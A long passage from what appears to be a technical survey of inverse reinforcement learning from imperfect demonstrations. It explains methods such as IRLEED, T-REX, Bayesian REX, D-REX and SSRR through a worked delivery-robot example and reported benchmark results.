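When several people provide demonstrations, the learner can try to estimate each person's skill while it learns the reward. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every demonstrator intends the optimal action but sometimes executes a different one, and that some people do so with more noise than others. It estimates these noise levels along with the reward and gives more weight to the people who seem more skilled. In tests on simulated control tasks, it significantly outperformed existing methods. It needs to know who gave each demonstration, and it cannot represent a person who intends the wrong action.

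Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, add that possibility. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i a precision βᵢ, which is the rationality parameter, and a bias εᵢ, which is the difference between the weights that the person acts on and the true weights θ. When actions have certain outcomes, the model is

Pᵢ(τ) ∝ exp(βᵢ(θ + εᵢ) · f(τ))

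where f(τ) lists the feature totals. For each person, the learner subtracts the totals that this formula predicts from the totals in the recordings. It moves εᵢ in the direction of that difference, and moves θ by the sum of all the differences, each weighted by βᵢ, so precise people have more influence on the shared reward. It lowers βᵢ when the recordings earn less than the formula predicts, judged by that person's own weights.

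The formula allows the learner to set θ to zero and explain each person's demonstrations entirely by their bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large biases in their neural-network version, which amounts to assuming that everyone has roughly the same reward. Biases in different directions then tend to cancel, while a bias that everyone shares ends up in θ. Several rewards can fit the demonstrations equally well, so Beliaev and Pedarsani don't guarantee that the method recovers the true one.

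Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL matches the demonstrators' average feature totals. If each person contributes the same number of recordings, its policy therefore earns only their average return, which is −6.41 for an operator with β = 1 on the delivery map. A robot that always takes the best route under the learned reward can earn −6, but only if the demonstrators' errors were random.

In a small grid world with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED improved on maximum-entropy IRL by 30.3% on average. Its advantage was largest when the demonstrators were biased but precise. Beliaev and Pedarsani also tested it on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with three demonstrators and no further practice for the agent in the simulator. They built this version on inverse soft-Q learning (IQ) and compared the two. The last two columns show the trained agent's return divided by the best demonstrator's.

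| Demonstrators' errors | Best demonstrator's return | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and biased | 171 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Random only | 213 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 166 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 277 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in all three flawed data sets, but it did not fully make up for the flaws. With biased demonstrators, its return was roughly 190, compared with about 270 from clean data. The simulated biases also suited the method, because the experimenters drew each demonstrator's bias independently at random, while real novices may well share a misconception.

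The results with human players were more modest. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained agent with recordings of skilled people playing two Atari games. IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for IQ. Both methods scored well below the average of either set of recordings, partly because the human recordings differed from the simulator in colour and timing.

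### Stating how bad each demonstrator is

Poiani and colleagues showed that weaker demonstrators can help narrow down the reward if the learner knows how weak they are, but their approach also required an optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. The designer states the most that each demonstrator's return can fall short of the optimum, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

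This can work even when nobody demonstrates the best route. Suppose one operator drives B and loses at most 1.5, while another drives C and loses at most 3. As before, the first limit means w is at most 3.5. C costs 9, so the second limit means no route costs less than 6. B costs 4 + w, so w is at least 2. With these two poor drives, w is therefore between 2 and 3.5, and A is a best route throughout that range. But the limits have to be tight. If the designer had allowed the second operator a loss of 4, w could be as low as 1, and the robot might drive B.

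Kim and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible return under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL.

The improvement depended on new demonstrators who knew different things, each of whom provided 100 trajectories. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data, but an early project may not have reliable data for this check.

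### Errors in the recording

A good demonstration can also look poor because the sensors misread it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi) adds an observation model to IRL. This model gives the probability of each sensor reading for each true state and action. The learner then averages over the trajectories that could have produced the recorded readings, weighted by how likely they are.

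Suppose the delivery robot's camera misses each muddy square 30% of the time, and the log shows four clean steps. The map has no four-step route without mud, so the operator must have driven either B, where the camera missed one muddy square, or D, where it missed two. At w = 3 and β = 1, the probability that the operator drove B is about 98.5%, so the learner can use the recording almost as if the camera had worked.

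This method requires knowing the camera's error rates in advance. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022) estimates them from the confidence scores that image-recognition software attaches to its readings. The paper assumes that the learner knows which yes-or-no features of a scene matter and that errors in different features are independent.

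In Arora and colleagues' main test, a robot watched videos of a person picking out blemished onions. The policy it learned matched the person's action in 96% of states. A simpler estimate of the camera's errors gave about 70%, and adversarial IRL, which had no model of those errors, reached at most 48%. In a sorting test with 12 good and 12 blemished onions, the robot threw out 8 blemished onions and 1 good one. With adversarial IRL, it threw out 5 blemished onions and 4 good ones. Arora and colleagues suggest that adversarial IRL did worse both because of the noise and because it needed more training data, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of noise alone.

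Shrestha (2025), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations*, also found that noise worsens adversarial IRL and modified the method to account for it. In four benchmark tasks, the changes were effective for learning the reward but less effective for reproducing the expert's behaviour.

### When every demonstration is poor

Finally, suppose the project has three recordings from one operator, all of route B. The best estimate of w is still 0.98, but the data are now about 11 times as likely under that value as under the true one, so repeating the mistake has made the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

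Confidence scores cannot help because the three recordings are identical, so none deserves more weight than the others. A filter for unusual recordings would keep all three. With only one demonstrator, IRLEED can explain the data equally well by a low penalty for mud or by a bias that offsets the true penalty, and it favours the low penalty because it penalises biases. With a perfect model of the camera, the designer would correctly conclude that the operator drove B. If the designer also knows that B loses at most 1.5 and that mud is never an advantage, w could still be anywhere between 0 and 3.5, and the robot could end up on either A or B.

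*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) learns its confidence scores during training and acknowledges a similar limit, that the data set must still contain demonstrations with useful knowledge. Here the learner has to infer that A is better than B, and three recordings of B don't contain that information.

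## How can a ranking of poor demonstrations replace good ones?

The learner cannot tell from three recordings of route B that A is better, because it has nothing to compare B with. Suppose instead that the operator has driven B, C and D, none of which is the best route, and an observer ranks B above C and C above D. B counts as 4 + w steps, C as 9 and D as 4 + 2w. B is better than C only if w is less than 5, and C is better than D only if w is more than 2.5. Route A counts as 6 steps, fewer than B whenever w is more than 2, so the robot will drive A under every value of w that fits the ranking, although nobody has shown it that route.

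Without the ranking, the same three recordings lead to the wrong route. They average one muddy square per trip, and maximum-entropy IRL, which reproduces that average, estimates w at 0.98 and sends the robot along B. With the ranking, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the three comparisons, with β = 1 and the step penalty fixed at 1, gives an estimate of 3.65 for w.

A perfect demonstration would add no information about w here. If the operator also drove A and the judge ranked it first, its place above B would imply that w is more than 2, and its place above D would imply that w is more than 1, but the ranking of the poor routes already implies both.

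It matters which poor routes the ranking contains. The comparison between the two worst, C and D, sets the lower limit on w that rules out B. If the judge had seen only B and C, the learner could infer only that w is less than 5. The Bradley-Terry fit would then keep lowering w, because that widens B's lead over C, until mud counted as a reward and the robot drove D.

### From a ranking to a trained agent

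In 2019, Brown and colleagues turned this idea into T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), a method for tasks with no list of features. It starts from recordings ranked from worst to best. The recordings need to contain only states, not the demonstrator's actions, so a video of the task can be enough.

A neural network gives a reward r(s) to each state. For each pair of trajectories in the ranking, the learner adds up the rewards along each trajectory and computes the Bradley-Terry penalty from the two totals, with β = 1. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any demonstration, does not fit the ranking because it gives both trajectories in every pair the same return.

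Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 recorded games of each. Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, so the learner cuts them into segments to get more training examples. It picks two recordings at random and takes a segment of 50 to 100 observations from the worse one. From the better one, it takes a segment of the same length that starts no earlier in the game, and treats this segment as preferred. For seven of the eight games, Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 such pairs. The rule about starting points prevents the learner from comparing a late stage of a poor game with an early stage of a good one, and it favours rewards that rise as the game progresses. Brown and colleagues also hid the score and the number of lives so that the network could not read them off the screen.

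Cutting recordings into segments can produce wrong labels. A segment gets its label from the whole recording, so a bad moment in a good game can count as better than a good moment in a bad game. Making the segments equally long can also remove the reason for a ranking. Route C is worse than B only because it is longer. If the designer cut both routes into single steps, no step of C would be worse than a step of B, and the muddy step of B would sometimes count as better than a clean step of C. The eighth game, a car race called Enduro, needed longer recordings. Agents trained on rewards from short segments scored no points there, so Brown and colleagues used 2,000 pairs of whole games and kept only every third to sixth frame.

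In the last step, the learner freezes the reward network and trains an agent on its output with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, more than nine days of play at the console's usual 60 frames per second, so T-REX saves human effort but not environment steps.

### Results on games and simulated robots

Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with two methods that imitate the demonstrator. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) infers the demonstrator's actions from the recordings and copies them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the agent against a classifier, as adversarial IRL does. GAIL performed badly with poor demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues gave it ten recordings as good as the best one, together with the actions.

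| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. Neither of the other methods beat the best demonstration in any game.

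The conditions were easier than an early project would face. The demonstrations came from PPO agents that Brown and colleagues had trained on the real score and saved at intervals, so their quality varied widely and in a regular way. They also ranked the demonstrations by the real score, so the ranking contained no mistakes. Rankings from human judges contain many, and a later section covers their effect. For each game, Brown and colleagues trained three agents and reported the one with the best average score, which a project without a known score could not do.

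Recordings of human beginners gave mixed results. For each of five games, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings and again ranked them by score. T-REX outscored the best beginner in three games, with 6,869 against 875 in Qbert, 1,092 against 470 in Space Invaders and 20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball. In Ms Pacman it scored 551 against the best beginner's 1,360, and in Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero.

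In tests with simulated robots, even fewer recordings could be enough. A one-legged robot called Hopper has to move forward as fast as it can without falling. Given only the nine worst recordings, T-REX trained an agent that travelled 15.1 units, compared with 3.7 in the best of those recordings and 15.9 for an agent trained on the true reward. With a robot called Ant, T-REX had 40 recordings, but its agent travelled only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 in the best of them. In all these robot tasks, Brown and colleagues added a hand-written penalty for effort to the learned reward, so the ranking did not supply the whole reward. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

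T-REX improved on poor demonstrations with far fewer judgements than an earlier method by Ibarz and colleagues. Its recordings could be ranked with 66 comparisons, while the earlier method used 3,400 during training. The earlier method also started from demonstrations that were on average 38 times better than T-REX's, and it beat the best of them in only three of nine games. However, it scored higher than T-REX in four of the seven games for which Brown and colleagues list results from both.

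### Where the learned reward went wrong

T-REX assumes that whatever separates a bad demonstration from a mediocre one also separates a mediocre one from an excellent one. Brown and colleagues checked this by computing the learned return of playthroughs much better than any demonstration. In five of the eight games, the learned return rose with the real score well beyond the range of the demonstrations. It followed the score less closely in Pong, Qbert and Hero.

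In Pong, the score is the difference between the two players' points, so an average of −2 means that the agent still tended to lose. All the demonstrations were losing games, and the better ones had closer scores. The learned reward favoured long, close games, which fits the ranking but doesn't match the goal of winning.

The agent's score was highest relative to the demonstrations on Qbert, even though the learned reward predicted the real score poorly in that game. The agent had found a repeatable way to score points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is right.

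T-REX scored zero on Hero, in which the agent must find its way through a maze, blow up walls, rescue people and fight enemies. Brown and colleagues point out that Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge also combine mazes with several objectives. *SPLASH!* (2025) attributes T-REX's trouble with such long games to their complexity and the difficulty of comparing different sections of them. A segment from one room of a maze provides little information about the value of a segment from another.

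The reward also stays fixed while the agent practises. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises this because the agent may reach states the demonstrations never covered, where the network's output is unreliable. *TROFI* (2025) instead applies T-REX to a ranked subset of a large stored data set, labels every state in the data set with the resulting reward, and trains the agent on that data. This avoids the 50 million frames of practice but requires a large store of recorded behaviour, which a new project may lack.

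### How much can each comparison rule out?

T-REX's results raise the question of when a learner can expect to outperform its demonstrators. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved that it will do so on average if

optimal return − demonstrators' average return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and d is the largest difference between the trained agent's discounted feature totals and those of an optimal agent. The absolute values of the learned weights must sum to at most 1. At γ = 0.99, if the error is 0.01 per state, the demonstrators must fall more than 2 short of the optimum, even if d is zero. Bad demonstrators are easier to beat, but only if the ranking produces an accurate learned reward.

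Brown and colleagues explain how it can do so when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With θ for the weights and f(τ) for the feature totals, a judgement that τⱼ is better than τᵢ requires

θ · (f(τⱼ) − f(τᵢ)) > 0

Each judgement therefore draws a flat boundary through the space of possible weights and rules out everything on one side. The part that survives is a half-space. If every new judgement removes half of the weights that remain, k judgements leave 1/2ᵏ of the original volume. Removing x% of the ambiguity then takes

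k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

judgements. For 99%, k is 6.6, so 7 judgements are enough, and 10 remove 99.9%. If this held in practice, a few minutes of a judge's time could replace a large set of expert demonstrations.

The halving is too optimistic, even with perfect judgements. The proof treats all wrong rewards as equally likely to fail any given comparison, but a nearly correct reward puts nearly all pairs in the right order, so few comparisons can rule it out. With two features and all directions equally likely, if a candidate's weights point at an angle φ from the true ones, a random comparison rules the candidate out with probability φ/π. On average, 1/(k + 1) of the volume is left after k comparisons. Seven comparisons then leave 12.5% instead of the 0.8% that halving would leave, and getting down to 1% takes 99. With 64 features, most candidates are close to a right angle from the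 truth, and seven comparisons leave about 0.9%, so halving is a good approximation at first. The candidates that survive longest also tend to do the least harm, since they disagree with the true reward about few pairs.

Real comparisons are not random either, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that drawing random constraints on the true reward is infeasible in practice. The pairs in a ranking also repeat much of the same information. The four delivery routes make six pairs, but the range from 2.5 to 5 follows from two of them, B over C and C over D. Twelve recordings make 66 pairs but have only about 479 million possible orders. Identifying the right order takes about 29 bits, and a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one. A judge who chose the comparisons well could sort the recordings with about 30 of them, and the remaining answers would follow from those.

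The ranking may hold even less information about the reward than that. Three routes can be ranked in six orders, but if mud lowers the reward, only three of those orders are possible for B, C and D. These orders correspond to w below 2.5, between 2.5 and 5, and above 5. Even a careful ranking can only place w in one of those ranges.

A full ranking may also be unnecessary. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* presents R4, a method that learns from graded ratings but uses only their order. If a person sorted the 12 recordings into three grades of four each, those 12 ratings would give the order of 48 of the 66 pairs. In tests on simulated robots, with ratings from people and from a computer, R4 matched or outperformed existing methods based on ratings or comparisons.

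The half-space argument also requires correct answers, because a wrong one removes the half that contains the true reward. If the judge put D above C by mistake, w would have to be between 0 and 2.5, and the robot might drive B. In the Bradley-Terry model, other comparisons can outweigh a wrong one.

The list of features must also be complete. If the designer had left out mud, no penalty or bonus per step could explain both B over C and C over D. The designer would at least know from the contradiction that either the list or the ranking was wrong. When a neural network learns its own features, there is no fixed list, and the argument applies only to the weights in the last layer, with the earlier layers held fixed.

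Brown and colleagues also prove that a complete ranking of all possible policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowing the optimal policy. But such a ranking includes the optimal policy, so the result does not show that poor demonstrations can replace it. Kim and colleagues constructed a case where poor demonstrations fail to do so, using a small data set from a task with a single decision. Every reward that maximises T-REX's likelihood on that data set places the truly best action well below another. A ranking is useful only if it contains the right contrasts, as in the delivery example with only B and C.

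### Keeping every plausible reward

T-REX produces a single reward even when many fit the ranking. On the second delivery map, the robot had to choose between a clean route of 8 steps and a route of 4 steps with one muddy square. The muddy route is better only if w is less than 4, so with an estimate of 3.65 the robot takes it. But if every value between 2.5 and 5 is equally plausible, the muddy route has only a 60% chance of being better, and a designer who saw only the estimate would not know that the choice was so close.

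*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with Bayesian REX, which samples many rewards in proportion to how plausible they are. It starts with random weights and repeatedly proposes a small change. If the new weights are more plausible, given the ranking and any prior assumptions, it accepts them. If they are less plausible, it accepts them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new plausibility to the old. The weights it passes through form the sample.

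Bayesian IRL, an older method, also samples reward functions, but it uses unranked demonstrations and has to work out the optimal behaviour for every reward function it evaluates. For an Atari game, that would take more than ten hours of training each time. Bayesian REX only has to multiply each reward function's weights by the feature totals of the ranked recordings. With 66 comparisons, it generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

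Brown and colleagues compared the two on small data sets, using 100 random six-by-six grid worlds with four known features. The poor demonstrations were random walks, cut off after 20 steps. For each method, they averaged the sampled rewards, trained a policy on the average, and measured how much less return that policy earned than an optimal one. Returns in these worlds could only range from −10 to 10.

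| Data and method | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked random walks, Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The same walks, Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Optimal demonstrations, Bayesian IRL | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

With ten ranked random walks, Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.026, while Bayesian IRL had a loss of 2.791. Bayesian IRL did not improve with more walks because it assumed a highly reliable demonstrator (β = 50), and more data could not correct that assumption. The gap between the two losses therefore reflects both the value of the ranking and Bayesian IRL's badly wrong model of the demonstrator.

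Brown and colleagues also tried a version of Bayesian IRL that accepts labels for good and bad demonstrations. They took the good demonstrations from the top of a ranking of 20 walks and the bad ones from the bottom. The method's lowest loss was 0.843, using the two best and two worst walks, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX using the full ranking.

The comparison with optimal demonstrations is more informative for an early project. Ranked random walks were about as good as the same number of optimal demonstrations when there were ten or more, but much worse when there were two or five. Two walks supply only one comparison, while two optimal demonstrations show that the expert's choice was at least as good as every alternative. Seven comparisons would remove 99% of the ambiguity if each one halved it. Five walks supply ten, but the policy still lost 0.393 in return. The formula is about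 the volume of ambiguity rather than lost return, so this result does not refute it, but it suggests that seven is too low a target for a real ranking.

A computer produced these rankings from the true reward, so every comparison was correct, and the method was given all four features in advance. The experiment shows what information a ranking of very poor behaviour can contain, but not how many recordings a human judge would have to rank.

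Optimal demonstrations are still valuable when available. When Brown and colleagues had only optimal demonstrations, they gave Bayesian REX random walks to rank below them. Its loss was 0.034 with 30 demonstrations, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian IRL. The random walks showed that the expert was better than chance, but there were no trajectories of intermediate quality to help separate good behaviour from the best.

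Bayesian REX also works on the Atari games, where it learns 64 features before it samples any weights. It learns them partly from the ranking and partly from tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting which action led from one frame to the next. Given the same 12 recordings as T-REX in five games, agents trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five and T-REX in three. The extra training on features may account for some of that improvement, but the ranking was still essential for learning them. When Brown and colleagues used the ranking only to set the weights, the agents scored about 180 in Beam Rider and nothing in Enduro. The sampled rewards can also give a lower bound on a policy's performance, which a later section covers.

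Two other methods represent uncertainty differently, and both generate their rankings without a judge. *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (2020) uses a Gaussian process to estimate the reward of each state and how uncertain that estimate is. *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (Huo, Wang and Xu) assumes that poor demonstrators act on a noisy estimate of the reward, and uses this model to give some comparisons more weight than others.

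Lin and Shin (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, keep T-REX's neural network but have it produce a mean reward μ and a variance σ² for each state and action. They intend the variance to be high for states and actions that good and bad demonstrators have in common. Ranking accuracy improved only slightly over T-REX, from 99.78% to 99.88% with Hopper and from 97.35% to 98.42% with Ant. They report a clearer improvement over T-REX in the agents trained on their reward, although both methods struggled with HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot.

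The variance probably does not measure uncertainty. In Lin and Shin's formula, the probability of a ranking depends on μ and σ² only through the sum of μ + σ²/2 along each trajectory. A higher variance therefore makes a trajectory look better, just as a higher mean does, and a ranking alone cannot separate the two. Lin and Shin also train the agent on the mean alone, so the agent has no reason to avoid states where the reward is uncertain.

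## Can demonstrations be ranked without a human judge?

An observer who has only recordings of route B has nothing to rank. In the paper that contains the half-space argument, Brown and colleagues propose creating the missing bad runs by computer. Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), copies the demonstrator, adds random actions to the copy, and assumes that runs with more random actions are worse. (A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, can also stand in for the judge, as a later section explains.)

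### Making the demonstrator worse

D-REX starts with behavioural cloning, in which the learner trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Unlike T-REX, it therefore requires demonstrations that include actions. The clone performs the task many times at several noise levels. At noise level ε, it acts at random with probability ε and follows its policy the rest of the time. The learner treats each run as better than every run with a higher noise level. T-REX then learns a reward from these comparisons and trains a new agent on it.

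For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used one demonstration of 1,000 steps and made five runs at each of 20 noise levels. For Atari games, they used ten demonstrations and made 20 runs at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100%. Both setups give the learner 100 ranked runs. In a game, these form 4,000 pairs of runs with different noise levels, and no one has to judge them. But the clone must act in the environment to produce the runs, so the delivery robot would have to make 100 trips, most of them erratic.

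We can learn about the reward from the noise if it changes how often a feature occurs. For example, if noisier runs cross more mud, mud is probably bad. A feature that is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

Brown and colleagues also show why the ranking should usually be right. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability q in every state, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. In a run of T steps, the expected number of poor actions is

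T × [1 − q(1 − ε)]

With q = 0.6 and T = 1,000, the clone makes about 400 poor choices without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. In long runs the actual number stays close to the average, so noisier runs nearly always contain more poor choices. The argument is based on the number of mistakes rather than their severity, and it assumes that the states in a run are independent.

### Results on robots and games

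Brown and colleagues compared D-REX with its own clone and with GAIL trained on the same demonstrations. For the games, they also trained an agent on a constant reward of 1 per step, to check whether D-REX had learned more than a bonus for staying alive.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Clone | GAIL | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | not tested |
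| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Qbert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, including by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. GAIL did better than D-REX on Hopper, where D-REX's results varied widely (the standard deviation was 1,574). In Pong, D-REX did worse than the cloned policy it started from. Its very high score in Qbert came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. As with T-REX, these figures are the best of three training runs, chosen by the true score.

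The constant reward beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Qbert without using any demonstrations, so much of D-REX's improvement in those games could come from staying alive longer. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for D-REX because an agent can survive indefinitely in either game by doing nothing. Agents trained with the constant reward learned almost nothing in these two games, but D-REX still beat the best demonstration.

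Nobody ranked the demonstrations, but the experimenters added some knowledge of their own. For each game, they included four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them below all the others. Without these recordings, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for surviving, and the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen to accumulate that reward. For the robots, they discarded pairs of noisy runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because the labels on such pairs are less reliable.

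*SPLASH!* (2025) still used D-REX as its main benchmark. *PROF* (2025) uses the same assumption as D-REX to choose among candidate reward functions that a language model writes as code. It favours those that give an expert's run a higher return than a copy of that run with added noise. Unlike D-REX, *PROF* requires expert demonstrations.

### When noise is a poor guide

D-REX assumes that the clone performs clearly better than random action, which may not be true early in a project. If the operator's first drives wander and never arrive, a clone of them will wander too, and adding random moves will hardly change the result. With q = 0.05, the expected number of poor choices in 1,000 steps rises only from 950 with no noise to 1,000 with complete noise. Cloning can also lose whatever skill the demonstrator has. On HalfCheetah, the demonstrator scored 188 and the clone −116.

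A task that gives reward only for success has a similar problem. If a robot arm never gets a plug into its socket, all its runs fail equally, whatever the noise level. D-REX would rank them anyway, and might learn to reward smooth movement.

The method also assumes that performance falls as noise rises. But Brown and colleagues found that a clone with no noise often got stuck, for instance by failing to launch a new ball in Breakout after losing one, so they set their lowest noise level for Atari at 2%. A clone of a cautious beginner could get stuck in the same way, and some random movement would then improve its performance.

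Even when both assumptions hold, the ranking may lack the information the learner needs. Suppose the delivery robot's clone always drives B, and the noise replaces B with one of the four routes at random. The average return falls from −7 without noise to −8 with full noise, as D-REX requires. But a quarter of the fully random runs take A, and D-REX ranks them below B. Fitting w to comparisons between the noiseless and fully random runs gives about 0.96, so the robot drives B. Maximum-entropy IRL got almost the same answer, 0.98, from the recordings of B alone.

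Suppose random moves within a route make the robot take 8 steps and cross 2 muddy squares at 25% noise, and 14 steps and 4 muddy squares at 50%. Ranking these runs below B is correct, but the ranking fits every w above −3, so it doesn't establish that mud is bad. The observer's ranking was more useful because C is long and clean while D is short and muddy. Random wandering makes a trip both longer and muddier, so it cannot show how many steps a muddy square is worth. D-REX therefore seems better suited to tasks like running forward, where noise mostly reduces the one thing that matters, than to tasks that involve a trade-off.

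### Measuring how much worse

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Take three runs with returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, from least to most noisy, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. The Bradley-Terry penalty is lowest when r₂ is equally far from both:

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

The noise levels don't appear in this equation. If two runs have 0% and 100% noise, a third run between them would get the same return whether its noise was 1% or 50%. In practice, a neural network can't set each return separately, because it must give the same state the same reward in every run. But the penalty still pulls the third run's return towards the midpoint.

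To find the real relationship, Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained agents in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve whose form depended on the task:

S(ε) = c / [1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))] + y₀

Here c sets the height of the curve, k its steepness, x₀ the noise level at its midpoint and y₀ its vertical position. This curve explained, on average, 99.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

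Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), has to estimate the curve without access to the true reward. It first runs adversarial IRL on the poor demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting runs with the rough reward, and fits the curve to those scores, which smooths out errors that vary from run to run. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that each run's total reward is as close as possible to the curve's value at that run's noise level.

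Adversarial IRL normally trains its classifier only on the demonstrations and the current policy's behaviour, so the rough reward is unreliable on noisy runs. Chen and colleagues therefore also add noise during that training, and call this version Noisy-AIRL.

The table compares SSRR and D-REX on runs from three sources. It gives the correlation between each method's learned reward and the true reward, averaged over five attempts.

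| Task | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, AIRL | D-REX, AIRL | SSRR, clone | D-REX, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Hopper | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Ant | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as an improvement from about 0.75 to about 0.95. The 0.95 is SSRR's average with Noisy-AIRL. The 0.75 appears to combine D-REX's results from cloned runs on HalfCheetah and Ant with its result from AIRL runs on Hopper. With cloned runs on all three tasks, as in the original method, D-REX averages 0.48. But SSRR averages only 0.49 on the same runs, so fitting a curve cannot make up for a bad clone. With Noisy-AIRL runs, D-REX averages 0.65, and most of SSRR's remaining advantage comes from Ant.

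Agents trained on SSRR's reward also performed better than those trained on D-REX's. From four Hopper demonstrations, the best of which scored 1,253, SSRR's agent reached 3,298 and D-REX's reached 1,574. For each method, Chen and colleagues learned five rewards and trained the agent on the one that correlated best with the true reward. This selection again requires knowing the true reward.

They also taught a real robot arm a table tennis topspin stroke from five weak strokes that a person demonstrated by guiding the arm. The robot returned the ball 32% faster than in the demonstrations, and the ball's downward acceleration, which reflects both gravity and spin, was 14% greater. These averages cover only ten successful strokes. The robot succeeded in 75% of its attempts, compared with 20% for plain adversarial IRL.

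SSRR still needs the rough reward to be approximately correct. If every demonstration contains the same mistake, adversarial IRL will probably learn to reward it, and fitting a smooth curve to the wrong scores won't correct the error.

### Ranking runs by date

A learner can also try to rank its existing recordings without making worse ones, but the ranking may not help much. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that the rankings from one such method, DemInf, correlate only weakly with how well the trained policies perform.

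If the recordings come from someone who is learning the task, the simplest ranking is by date. Suppose the delivery operator drove D on the first day, C on the second and B on the third. Ranking later drives above earlier ones gives the same order as the observer did, and therefore the same limits on w.

Brown and colleagues tested this in the T-REX paper. Their simulated robot recordings came from an agent at successive points in its training, and they ranked the recordings by when the agent produced them instead of by their true returns. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets of recordings. With the nine worst Hopper recordings, its agent travelled 10.7 units, compared with 15.1 under the correct ranking. With the 24 worst HalfCheetah recordings, ranking by time did slightly better than the correct ranking (154.7 against 143.4), though the results varied a great deal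 between runs. T-REX failed to beat the best demonstration on the larger set of Ant recordings, where it had also failed with the correct ranking.

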